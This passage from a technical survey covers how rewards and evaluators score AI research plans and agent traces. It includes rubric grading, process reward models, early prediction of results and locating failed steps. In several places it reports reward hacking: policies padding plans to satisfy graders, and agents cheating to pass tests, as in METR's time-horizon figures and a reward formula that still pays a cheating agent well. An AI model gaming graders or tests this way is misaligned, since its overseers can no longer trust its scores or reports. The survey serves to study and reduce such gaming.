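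The loss in performance may be larger when the overseer is a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits the grid with the boxes. In the original results, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with perfect approval. The best run with a learned overseer also had no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and longer training might narrow the gap.

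### Rubrics taken from published papers

Goel and colleagues helped their evaluator judge plans in advance by basing its criteria on completed research. A paper describes both a problem and a solution, so a model that has read it can write criteria that would be hard to think of from the problem alone. For each paper, Llama 4 Maverick proposed up to three research goals, each with 15 criteria and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each list to ten criteria and selected the best goal. One goal, for example, is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover things the goal leaves out, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

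The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the grader was a frozen copy of it that was also given the rubric. For each criterion, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated. The guidelines cover matters such as vagueness, overlooked flaws, unnecessary cost and consistency with the rest of the plan. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for plans over 750 words. The penalty was added because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

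In tests with a smaller policy of 4 billion parameters, grading with both goal-specific criteria and general guidelines worked better than grading with either alone. The full method raised the share of criteria met, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, from 12.0 percent to 29.7 percent. The share reached 20.9 percent without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8 percent without the general guidelines.

To evaluate the 30-billion-parameter policy, 25 machine-learning experts compared the plans it wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison.

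| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clearer to execute | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the share of criteria that the experts judged to be met rose from 73.8 to 79.8 percent. The gain was modest but fairly consistent. When all three experts agreed on a winner, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice.

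The trained plans were weakest on feasibility, probably because of the Qwen grader used for the reward. As training went on, this grader's scores for cost efficiency rose, while scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, fell. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the Qwen grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

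Goel and colleagues also trained versions of the model on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects. The medical version scored 15 percent higher, in relative terms, than the original model on machine-learning goals, and it did better on the preprint goals than the version trained on preprints. They conclude that the models learned what is generally desirable in a research plan. But only language models graded these tests, so the trained models may partly have learned what such graders score highly.

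### Task-specific criteria and consistency

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *PaperGym* that a policy can satisfy many such criteria by paraphrasing the question. They asked a language model which criteria it could infer directly from the question, and it picked out 31.3 percent of those in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning test set. When Wang and colleagues instead wrote each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experiments, the share fell to 3.7 percent.

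A lower share isn't always better. The 500-euro limit in the Lyon rubric comes straight from the request, but a plan that exceeds it is still bad. A rubric made up mostly of hidden criteria could also reward guessing what the paper's authors did, even when another method would have worked just as well.

Wang and colleagues calculate the reward as

R = 0.7 × R_specific + 0.3 × R_general,

where R_specific is the share of ten task-specific criteria that the plan meets, and R_general is the share of seven general criteria adapted from Goel and colleagues' guidelines. They also tried weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for the specific part. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, 0.7 gave the best results on both of their own tests.

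One general criterion requires each part to be consistent with the overall plan. Failing it lowers the score by 0.3/7, or about 0.04, while failing one specific criterion lowers it by 0.07. A plan that contradicts itself can therefore score higher than a consistent plan that leaves out one detail. In Goel and colleagues' method, an inconsistency cancels every criterion it affects, so the penalty can be much larger. If it affects four of the ten, the plan loses 0.4.

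The policy first learned to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that could see the rubric, then learned from the reward through reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6.

The second stage had mixed effects on the smallest model. Three language-model judges compared its plans with those of the untrained model, and the table shows how often the trained model won.

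| Criterion | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | 66.0% | 71.1% |
| Novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Execution quality | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Expected impact | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |

Wang and colleagues give two reasons. First, nearly two thirds of the specific criteria concern the proposed method, so training rewarded novelty more than sound experiments. Second, the policy wrote longer plans to match more criteria, which they describe as reward hacking. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study similarly noticed that plans tended to be more complicated and harder to carry out.

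### Averages over the sections of a plan

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, score plans by section. They took research ideas from 200 papers at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and wrote yes/no questions about what any reasonable plan for each idea should contain. The questions cover the introduction, key literature, methods, initial experiments, and resources and ethics. The score for a plan is

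score = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5,

where each a is the share of questions in one section with the answer yes. This prevents a section with many questions from dominating the score, but it also gives methods no more weight than the introduction.

With a simple prompt, GPT-5 averaged 60.9 percent on the introduction, 47.7 on literature, 70.9 on methods, 56.7 on experiments and 73.8 on resources and ethics. Its overall score was 62.0. If its plans had scored zero on methods, the overall score would still have been 47.8, higher than the 45.7 that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored with complete plans.

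Judges answer these questions fairly reliably. Huang and colleagues had people grade 30 plans and compared their answers with those of several models. The judge they chose, o4-mini, had an F1 score of 0.887, though about 14 percent of its yes answers were wrong. All the judges they tested were too lenient on balance. Longer plans tended to score higher for some models because they mention more of what the questions cover.

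Choosing the better of two plans seems to be harder than checking whether a plan mentions a specific item, such as a control experiment. In Goel and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. Two people answering Huang and colleagues' questions reached a kappa of 0.768. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

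Training a model to imitate reference plans works less well than training it on scores. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-4.1 models on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans, and the models performed worse overall and produced more invented content in the literature sections. Goel and colleagues' smaller policy dropped from 12.0 to 3.4 percent after similar training, because it copied the style of the references and began to miss explicit requirements. Wang and colleagues saw small gains for their two smaller models and a loss for the largest. A single reference shows only one of many acceptable plans, and Goel and colleagues' references were often vague.

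### Learning from an expert's written feedback

An expert who reads the policy's latest plans can respond to new faults that appear during training and that a rubric written in advance doesn't cover. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert reading this would take. The task was to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, all came from two research training programmes.

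The policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second copy of Haiku acted as the reward model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert. It wrote a detailed review of each plan and then scored the plan. Its reviews were used to improve the reward model.

Ye and Benton first trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average by 18 points and took on the order of 100,000 expert reviews. They used this gain as the maximum and measured the other methods by

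share of gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / 18.

| Source of the reward | Share of gap recovered | Expert reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own scores | 100%, by definition | On the order of 100,000 |
| Haiku with the expert's grading prompt | 39% | Only to check when to stop |
| Haiku with rubrics based on the reviews | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Haiku fine-tuned on the reviews | 100% | About 10 times fewer |

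The rubrics therefore did no better than the plain grading prompt. Fine-tuning the reward model worked much better. In the cheaper of two successful versions, the model was trained on 3,000 reviews of the original policy's plans, then on another 1,500 reviews of new plans after every 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

A parallel experiment with short stories shows that the written reviews were important. A reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each update. One trained on the reviews without the scores did as well as one trained on both, and closed about 80 percent of the gap.

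Even the less demanding version would be a lot of work for human experts. If a review took 45 minutes, the time Goel and colleagues allotted to a comparison, the first 3,000 reviews would take 2,250 hours, ten times as long as their whole expert study. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Recovering the full gap means that the plans scored as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as those produced by direct training, but it doesn't show whether the experiments would work.

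### From a good score to a good result

None of these research-planning experiments carried out the plans. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider expert preference a useful proxy when a person will revise the plan before using it. The 73.4 percent in their table for better research outcomes is the experts' prediction. The same experts found the trained model's plans less feasible and less clear to execute, which could make them less likely to succeed.

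Ye and Benton's analysis of reward models helps explain why the link matters. Suppose each training step makes an output more or less likely in proportion to its advantage A, the reward model's score relative to the average for the same task. The expert's average score then changes by about

ΔJ ≈ η E[R × A],

where R is the expert's score and η is the size of the training step. Training should help if the two scores are positively correlated among plans for the same task. In practice, the correlation fell during training, and the expert's score sometimes dropped even while the correlation was still positive.

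The same formula applies if R is the result of carrying out the plan. Suppose the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the expert's, and the expert's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with actual results. If the reward model's disagreements with the expert are unrelated to the results, its scores have a correlation with the results of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. But given only these two figures, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. It could be negative if, for instance, the reward model gives higher scores to elaborate plans and those fail more often.

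Farquhar and colleagues' two-step programming task provides some direct evidence, because separate tests measured how well the final code worked. Training the first step only on an imperfect judgement made in advance produced better code than also rewarding that step for the second step's flawed score. However, a result from such a short task is little evidence about a research project that takes months.

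In a field where experiments are cheap, a developer could measure how well scores predict the success of research plans. They would score a set of plans, carry out a random sample and compare the scores with the results. The sample would have to include plans with low scores, because otherwise the developer wouldn't learn whether those plans would have worked just as well.

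## Scoring records of what an agent did

Once an agent has carried out a plan, an evaluator can check what happened instead of predicting it, because the trace records what the agent did and what its tools returned. For the Lyon trip, the evaluator can compare the dates on the hotel's confirmation with those on the train tickets. But traces present their own difficulties, and methods that work for maths solutions don't always work for traces.

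### How a trace differs from a written solution

Much of a trace comes from outside the agent, such as search results, error messages and program output. The evaluator has to judge each action together with its result, and the result can be misleading. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, describe an agent that wrote a program to map deforestation, with a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads. The program ran normally and reported that it had saved the picture, but the zone wasn't in it. They call this a silent error. The error doesn't show in the text of the trace, so an evaluator has to open the file to find it.

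Some actions are also permanent. Someone solving a maths problem can cross out a wrong line, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. A low score after such an action may improve the next version of the agent, but it can't prevent the action itself.

Steps that look like mistakes can be useful. In another of Qiu and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to read a column called "dataset" from an unfamiliar file and gets an error, because the file has no such column. The agent learns from the error that it has to look at the file's real structure. Qiu and colleagues found that existing process reward models often gave such steps low scores even when the agent later reached the right answer.

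Traces are also long; a coding agent may take hundreds of steps to fix one fault. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, as distinct from the amount of text a model can read at once. When a trace is longer than an evaluator can read at once, the evaluator has to work from a summary or a selection of steps, which may leave out the step that mattered.

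An agent may reason privately before it acts. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't have access to this chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so they can score only actions and visible output and can't penalise bad reasoning behind an acceptable action.

### Why the final result is not enough

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an extreme example of how cheating can affect a score. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR doesn't consider these figures robust. An evaluator given only the result of the final check can't distinguish honest work from cheating.

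*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) discusses other weaknesses of rewarding coding agents only for passing tests. Every successful trace gets the same reward, whether the agent went straight to the fault or spent a hundred steps searching the code. The tests may also be unreliable, or too weak to detect a bad fix. And if every attempt at a task fails, the rewards don't show which came closest.

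Training algorithms often compare a group of attempts at the same task. On hard tasks, it is common for every attempt in a group to fail, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. If each of eight attempts has a 5 percent chance of success, this happens in about two thirds of groups.

### Scoring each step with access to the files

Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a process reward model with 4 billion parameters, for agents that analyse data. It receives the task, the earlier steps, its own scores and comments on those steps, and the current step with its result. It can then write and run code to inspect the data, and can call other models to answer questions about documents and images. When it has seen enough, it explains its judgement and gives one of three scores:

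- 1 for a sound step that advances the solution.
- 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct, such as a wrong column name, and that produces useful feedback.
- 0 for an error from which the agent can't recover.

The training set has over 7,000 examples. A large Qwen model attempted each task four times, and Qiu and colleagues kept only the tasks where the final answers differed. Language models then labelled the steps using error categories that human experts had checked. The experts agreed with 86 percent of the labels in a sample of 100.

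The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, when each method chose among 4, 8 or 16 traces.

| Method | 4 traces | 8 traces | 16 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.66 | 37.11 | 38.00 |
| Qwen maths process reward model, 72B | 30.22 | 31.33 | 29.11 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.66 | 33.11 | 34.22 |
| The policy judging its own traces, 235B | 35.55 | 37.56 | 39.77 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.11 | 39.77 | 40.89 |

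The reward model trained on maths did worse than a simple vote, and its accuracy fell when it had 16 traces to choose from instead of 8. DataPRM was best throughout, but with 16 traces it led a judge 58 times its size by only about 1 point. On the 78 ScienceAgentBench tasks that Qiu and colleagues used, DataPRM scored 25.64 percent and the large judge scored 24.36 percent, a difference of one task.

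Qiu and colleagues conclude that interaction with the environment is critical, but in their results it helped only slightly. With 16 traces, a version that only reasoned about the text scored 38.89, and one that could also run code on the real files scored 39.77. Adding the middle score of 0.5 raised this to 40.89. Running code also takes time. DataPRM needed about 25 seconds per sample, compared with 15 for GenPRM, though checking samples in parallel reduced DataPRM's time to 3.3 seconds.

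For reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues combined the final result with the mean of the step scores:

R = (1 − β) × outcome + β × (s₁ + … + s_T)/T,

with β = 0.5. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it. With outcomes of 1 or 0, this guarantees that every right answer beats every wrong one. A trace with a wrong answer has a 0 for its last step, so its mean is below 1 and its total below 0.5. A trace with a right answer starts from 0.5 and gains something from its last step.

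A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way reached 78.73 percent on DABench and 64.84 percent on TableBench, two other sets of data questions, and beat a version trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only version stopped improving after about 200 training steps, by which time its outputs had become less varied.

*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate a computer, also averages step scores, so a longer run doesn't score higher just for having more steps. Both systems then give every step in a trace the same credit. *SeekJudge* leaves assigning separate credit to each step for future work.

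### Scoring the finished trace against a rubric

Han and colleagues call their evaluator a process reward model, but it gives one score to a finished trace rather than scoring each step. A second model first writes a rubric for the software fault in question. The rubric covers which files or functions the agent should examine, what kind of change it should make, whether it searches, edits and tests in a sensible order, and how many steps are reasonable. The score is the usual weighted sum, except that a trace can partly meet a criterion and get any value from 0 to 1 for it. A criterion that names a particular file could penalize an agent that finds a good fix somewhere else.

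The evaluator is trained with the preference loss on two kinds of trace pairs. In an execution pair, one trace passes the tests and the other fails. In a rubric pair, both traces are plausible, and a judge using the rubric prefers the one in which the agent worked better.

The policy's reward combines this score with the test result:

R = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail, and R = γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass,

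where γ is between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, for example, failing traces earn between 0 and 0.3 and passing traces between 0.7 and 1. The rubric can rank failures against each other, and successes against each other, but it can never lift a failure above a success.

This protects the policy from a mistaken rubric, but not from a mistaken test. With the same γ, an agent that passes the tests by cheating earns at least 0.7, because a low rubric score can only reduce its bonus above that amount. An honest agent whose fix fails the tests always earns less.

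Han and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. To get enough tasks, they had language models insert faults into 77 software projects and kept 60,000 of about 140,000 results. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source projects, where hidden tests check whether the agent's change works. The table shows the percentage of faults each model fixed.

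| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on test results only | Trained on test results and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 37.8 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| 30B | 59.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

The rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points, and the policies trained with it used about 10 percent fewer tokens per fault. With 500 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Training the smaller model on test results alone seems to have made it slightly worse, and with the rubric it scored only 1.1 points higher than with no reinforcement learning.

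SWE-bench Verified is also an imperfect measure of ability. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench come from weak tests or from solutions that leaked into training data.

#### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

Han and colleagues also use the evaluator while the agent is working. At each step, the policy proposes several actions. The evaluator scores the trace so far with each action added, and the agent carries out only the most promising one. This raised the larger model's result from 63.5 to 71.2 percent. Running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing among them reached 69.9 percent, but took 64 minutes per fault instead of 37 and required three times as many executed actions.

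Having an evaluator screen each action in advance was meant to save time, but it also suits actions that an agent can't undo. It could, for example, stop an agent from paying for the wrong hotel nights. Coding tasks in a closed test environment don't show how well this would work, because a bad edit there only wastes time.

### Checking intermediate results separately

The evaluators described so far all rely on a language model's overall judgement of a step or a trace. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, use fixed rules instead. Their verifier looks for artifacts, which are explicit items in the trace that a program can check. It checks whether quoted passages appear in the sources for research questions, reruns the tests the agent wrote for code, and checks the numerical equations for maths.

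Each check uses only the artifact and the records needed to test it. Rewriting the surrounding explanation or learning that the final answer was wrong doesn't change the result, so fluent writing can't raise the score the way it can with a learned evaluator.

The verifier passes its scores, with the number of the step that produced each artifact, to a separate part of the training program. The reward for step t is

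r_t = w × E × [t = T] + (1 − w) × p_t.

E is the outcome reward, [t = T] is 1 for the last step and 0 for the others, and p_t is the sum of the weighted checks on artifacts from step t. The p_t values add up to at most 1 across all steps. Unlike the averages in DataPRM and *SeekJudge*, this scoring method rewards the step that produced the artifact. A developer can replace the set of checks without changing the rest of the program.

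The first 50 updates use w = 1, so only the outcome counts. After that, the program draws a new w at random between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts. If the attempts in a group are all correct or all wrong, the outcomes cancel out, but the policy still learns from the checks.

When w is small, a trace with a wrong answer can earn more than one with a right answer. If w is 0.3, a trace with a wrong answer that passes every check earns 0.7, while a trace with a right answer and a process score of 0.4 earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Han and colleagues' formula prevents this. Xu and colleagues accept it in return for a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome, and because the weights are random, no single balance dominates training.

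On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.18 percent, compared with 57.73 percent after standard training on outcomes.

The main limitation is that someone has to write the rules. For the Lyon trip, a check that compared the nights on the hotel confirmation with the nights between the two trains would catch the faulty booking every time, but the developer would have to foresee that kind of mistake. A passed check also proves only the property it tests, as Xu and colleagues stress. An agent could write correct equations that have nothing to do with the question, and if every equation has the same weight, a few trivial ones would offset an important one that failed.

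### Predicting the result from an unfinished trace

Running a coding agent to the end takes a lot of compute, and many runs are hopeless long before they finish. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the first part of a trace whether the final tests will pass. They estimate the probability of success from a given point, as rollouts do, but they have a language model judge the steps so far instead of completing the run many times.

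The judge doesn't have to get the probability right. Suppose that its scores for several unfinished attempts at one task are all too high by the same amount b:

s = V + b,

where V is the true probability of success. Subtracting the group's average removes b, and the ranking is unaffected. Yao and colleagues therefore always compare attempts at the same task after the same number of steps.

Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), selects among attempts as follows:

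1. The agent makes eight attempts of 20 steps each.
2. A search program retrieves lessons from similar past tasks, such as which kinds of evidence deserve little trust.
3. A language model reads the attempts and the lessons, and writes one weighted rubric for the whole group.
4. The judge scores every attempt against the rubric and cites evidence from the trace.
5. The agent continues from the best attempts for another 20 steps. The method drops any continuation that scores lower than the point it started from.

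The lessons come from earlier groups of attempts in which the judge ranked most pairs wrongly. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the attempts with their test results and explained what the judge had missed. Yao and colleagues kept each lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking.

The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified faults that the selected attempt fixed, and the tokens used per fault, in millions.

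| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 58.6 | 3.15 | 64.5 | 0.64 |
| SWE-RM, a trained reward model, on finished traces | 61.6 | 25.67 | 67.6 | 5.27 |
| Rubrics written for each group, on finished traces | 63.4 | 25.95 | 69.4 | 5.38 |
| CER after 20 steps | 64.8 | 3.96 | 68.6 | 1.89 |
| CER after 60 steps | 67.6 | 9.14 | 71.4 | 5.01 |
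| Best of eight finished traces | 76.2 | 25.19 | 78.6 | 5.11 |

For Nemotron, 20 steps of CER were enough to beat every method that read the finished traces, using about a quarter more tokens than a single run. With more than 20 steps, the comparison favours CER because it keeps sampling new continuations of the best attempts, while the other two evaluators choose from eight independent attempts. Part of CER's lead probably comes from this search.

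Some attempts had also finished within the first 20 steps. On the faults where no attempt had finished that early, CER beat group rubrics by 1.8 points for Nemotron but trailed them by 1.1 points for Qwen. The results are still good for an evaluator that sees only the beginning of each trace.

Judging the attempts side by side mattered most. When Yao and colleagues showed the judge one attempt at a time, average results on 100 faults dropped by 4 points for Nemotron and 3 for Qwen. Removing the lessons lowered the averages by 1.3 and 2.3 points, respectively.

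#### Training on unfinished traces

Yao and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores for the first 40 steps of each attempt, stopping the attempt there. Here GPT-5.6 Sol wrote task-specific rubrics in advance from past attempts with known test results. The trained model fixed 51.6 percent of the test faults, up from 44.5 percent before training. Training on complete runs and test results gave 49.7 percent, and using the test results to train only the first 40 steps gave 49.8 percent.

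CER used 52.7 percent fewer tokens during training than the version with complete runs, not counting the tokens for the past attempts needed to write the rubrics. The margin of error for the 2-point lead covers only variation in testing, so another training run might give a different result.

The scores agreed with the test results on only 60.9 percent of the pairs in which one attempt passed and the other failed, yet they train a policy at least as well as the tests do. One reason is that the scores provide a training signal more often. When Yao and colleagues ran the attempts to the end, all eight had the same result in 43.8 percent of the groups, so the tests provided no signal there. CER still gave usable differences in 83 percent of these groups.

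Rubric weights mattered more here than in the earlier comparisons on chat responses. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to overweight secondary habits and underweight the main way a task goes wrong. When Yao and colleagues fitted the weights to past test results, agreement on separate pairs rose from 66.4 to 72.9 percent. Those pairs came from the same attempts as the pairs used for fitting, so the gain on new attempts is probably smaller.

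#### How early a prediction can work

On one of the three splits of the data, Yao and colleagues repeated the training with shorter traces. The model fixed 48.1 percent of the test faults when trained on the first 10 steps of each trace, 48.3 percent with the first 20, 49.8 percent with the first 30 and 52.7 percent with the first 40. In a typical run, the agent first edited code at step 22 and first tested an edit at step 28, so the shorter traces often contained only exploration.

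Whether an agent has opened the relevant files is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. Yao and colleagues tried to predict the result of a run from the share of the reference solution's files that the agent had opened. The measure worked best at step 25, where it ranked a successful run above a failed one 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agents often find the right file but write an incorrect fix.

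According to Yao and colleagues, agents correct small mistakes, for example by opening a more relevant file, but rarely abandon a wrong theory of what caused the problem. This is why an evaluator can predict the likely result well before the end of the trace.

### Scores that rise with length

CER works only for comparisons at the same step. To test whether it could also track one trace over time, Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron run for each of the 500 faults and scored it every 10 steps, without a comparison group. They used the same lessons throughout each run so that any change in score would come from the trace.

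| | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.431 | 0.852 |
| Cross-entropy against the final result | 0.755 | 3.514 |

Both columns cover the same runs with the same final results, so a good estimate of the chance of success would have had roughly the same average in both. Because about 59 percent of this model's attempts succeed, the mean score was too low at step 10 and much too high at step 100.

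The scores also became less accurate, as measured by cross-entropy. Answering 0.5 for every run would give 0.693, and the judge was already slightly worse than that at step 10. A value of 3.514 is equivalent to giving each run's actual result a probability of only 3 percent. The judge had become almost certain of success in many runs that failed.

A likely explanation is that a long trace contains more of the things a rubric lists. By step 100, the agent has usually edited something, run some tests and written about its progress, whether or not the fix is right. As the trace grows, the judge finds evidence that more criteria are met and little evidence that they aren't.

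This makes the scores unsuitable as rewards for individual steps. If each step were rewarded by how much it raised the score, a policy could learn to get more reward by working longer, because the score here rises by an average of 0.42 over 90 steps, or nearly 0.05 for every ten, with no change in the result. Averaging over steps, as *SeekJudge* does, wouldn't remove the problem, because the judge's scores for later steps would still be too high.

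Comparing attempts at the same step removes the excess as long as it is the same for every attempt. Yao and colleagues suggest that calibrating each step separately could also help. During training, they always compared traces at step 40. The attempts of the policy trained this way became shorter over time, while those of policies trained on test results became longer.

The result comes from one judge and one kind of task, and a judge trained on unfinished traces might do better. But developers who plot an evaluator's score over a run should first check whether the score also rises in runs that fail.

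### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know where a run failed. Early tests suggested that evaluators were bad at finding this point. Who and When (2025) collects failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. TRAIL (2025) contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent at finding and classifying them.

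AgentRewardBench (2025) tests LLM judges on an easier judgement, whether a web agent's run succeeded as a whole. It has 1,302 runs with expert verdicts. None of the 12 judges in the original comparison was best on every kind of task.

These results come from models more than a year old. Current models probably do better, but the 2026 results from *AgentProcessBench* show that long traces are still a problem.

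*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a method that needs neither a judge's written opinion nor step labels. It compares a language model's internal representation of each step with a reference built from a small number of unlabelled traces. A simplified version, which uses the direction of the representation but not its size, found the decisive step in 22 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of traces. The full version was usually better, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Always picking the longest step was right in 8 to 20 percent of cases. The judges' 14.2 percent from 2025 falls within that range, so they may have done little better than this crude rule, although the two figures come from separate studies.

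Another approach is to train a model specifically to find errors. The difficulty is that most steps in a failed run are fine. If 2 of 100 steps are wrong, a model that calls every step correct is right 98 percent of the time and finds nothing. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) therefore uses a product for failed runs:

R = 0.7 × (R_c × R_i) + 0.3 × V.

R_c measures how well the model accepts correct steps, R_i measures how well it catches incorrect ones, and V is 1 if its verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Calling every step correct makes R_i zero, and calling every step wrong makes R_c zero, so either shortcut makes their product zero. V lets the model earn some reward early in training, when it may not catch any mistakes and the product would always be zero.

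Suppose that R_c and R_i are simply the shares of correct and wrong steps that the model labels accurately. If it flags one of the two wrong steps, also flags 10 of the 98 correct ones, and labels the run as failed, then R_i is 0.5, R_c is 0.90, and the reward is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3, or about 0.61. If it labeled every step as correct but still labeled the run as failed, the reward would be only 0.3.

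## When every part passes and the whole fails

Sometimes every part of an output is acceptable by itself and the fault lies in how the parts fit together. An evaluator that looks only for the step that went wrong can miss this kind of fault, and its scores for the parts can all be accurate while their total is wrong.

### When a sum of part scores is exact

Take a plan with two parts, a and b, and let Q(a, b) be its quality. A sum of separate scores, f(a) + g(b), can match the quality of every plan only if swapping one part changes the quality by the same amount whatever the other part is:

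Q(a, b) − Q(a′, b) = Q(a, b′) − Q(a′, b′).

With more than two parts, this has to hold for every pair while the other parts stay fixed. The trains and the hotel don't meet this condition, but the activities in Lyon nearly do, since swapping Saturday's museum for a concert is about equally good or bad whichever tour the traveller takes on Friday.

Suppose the traveller would be happy with either Lyon or Marseille. There is one train and one hotel for each city, and a plan has quality 1 if its train and hotel are for the same city and 0 if they aren't.

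| | Hotel in Lyon | Hotel in Marseille |
|---|---|---|
| Train to Lyon | 1 | 0 |
| Train to Marseille | 0 | 1 |

The two matching plans together use each train and each hotel once, and so do the two mismatched plans. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, whatever scores an evaluator gives the individual trains and hotels. The additive score with the smallest squared error gives all four plans 0.5, so it can't rank them.

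An evaluator could instead give 1 point each for the Lyon train and the Lyon hotel and nothing for the Marseille train or hotel. Best-of-N selection among all four plans would then pick the Lyon plan, which is sound and scores 2. But the Marseille plan, which is just as good, would score 0, below both mismatched plans, which score 1 each.

Other aggregation rules, such as the product or the minimum, also fail if a higher part score never lowers the total. To rank matching plans above mismatched ones, the Lyon train would need a higher score than the Marseille train when the hotel is in Lyon and a lower score when it is in Marseille, but a train scored separately gets the same score in both cases. The evaluator needs both parts as input, as a process reward model has when it scores the hotel booking given the earlier train booking.

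A part can also fail while the whole succeeds. Suppose the agent in the Lyon trace notices the wrong hotel dates right after booking and changes them free of charge. The traveller now gets the right trip, so the harm done by the wrong booking depends on a later step. But if the correction scores 0.95, the mean of the step scores rises only from 0.84 to 0.85, and the minimum stays at 0.10.

### Solving the parts but not the problem

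Researchers can use math problems to measure how often a model gets the parts right but the whole wrong. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 list milestones, intermediate results with answers that a program can check, for each of 354 problems. The lists left out the final step, which joins the milestones into a solution.

Six models then attempted each milestone separately. They also attempted each whole problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the list plus all the milestone answers. Each model had eight attempts each time, and one right answer counted as solving it. A problem is in the composition gap if the model solves every milestone separately but never solves the whole problem, even when given all the milestone answers.

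| Model | Problems in the composition gap | After removing grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| The same, trained on final answers | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| The same, trained on final answers and milestones | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.3% | 25.4% |

Wang, Ma and colleagues chose problems where Qwen3-8B-Base had solved every milestone but failed the whole problem in eight attempts, so these shares are not general rates. The last three models played no part in the selection, but they still show a gap between solving the milestones and solving the whole problem.

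Even the right-hand column overstates how often models fail to combine what they have. Two of the researchers classified 100 problems that one of the trained Qwen models had failed at every level of help:

| Explanation | Problems |
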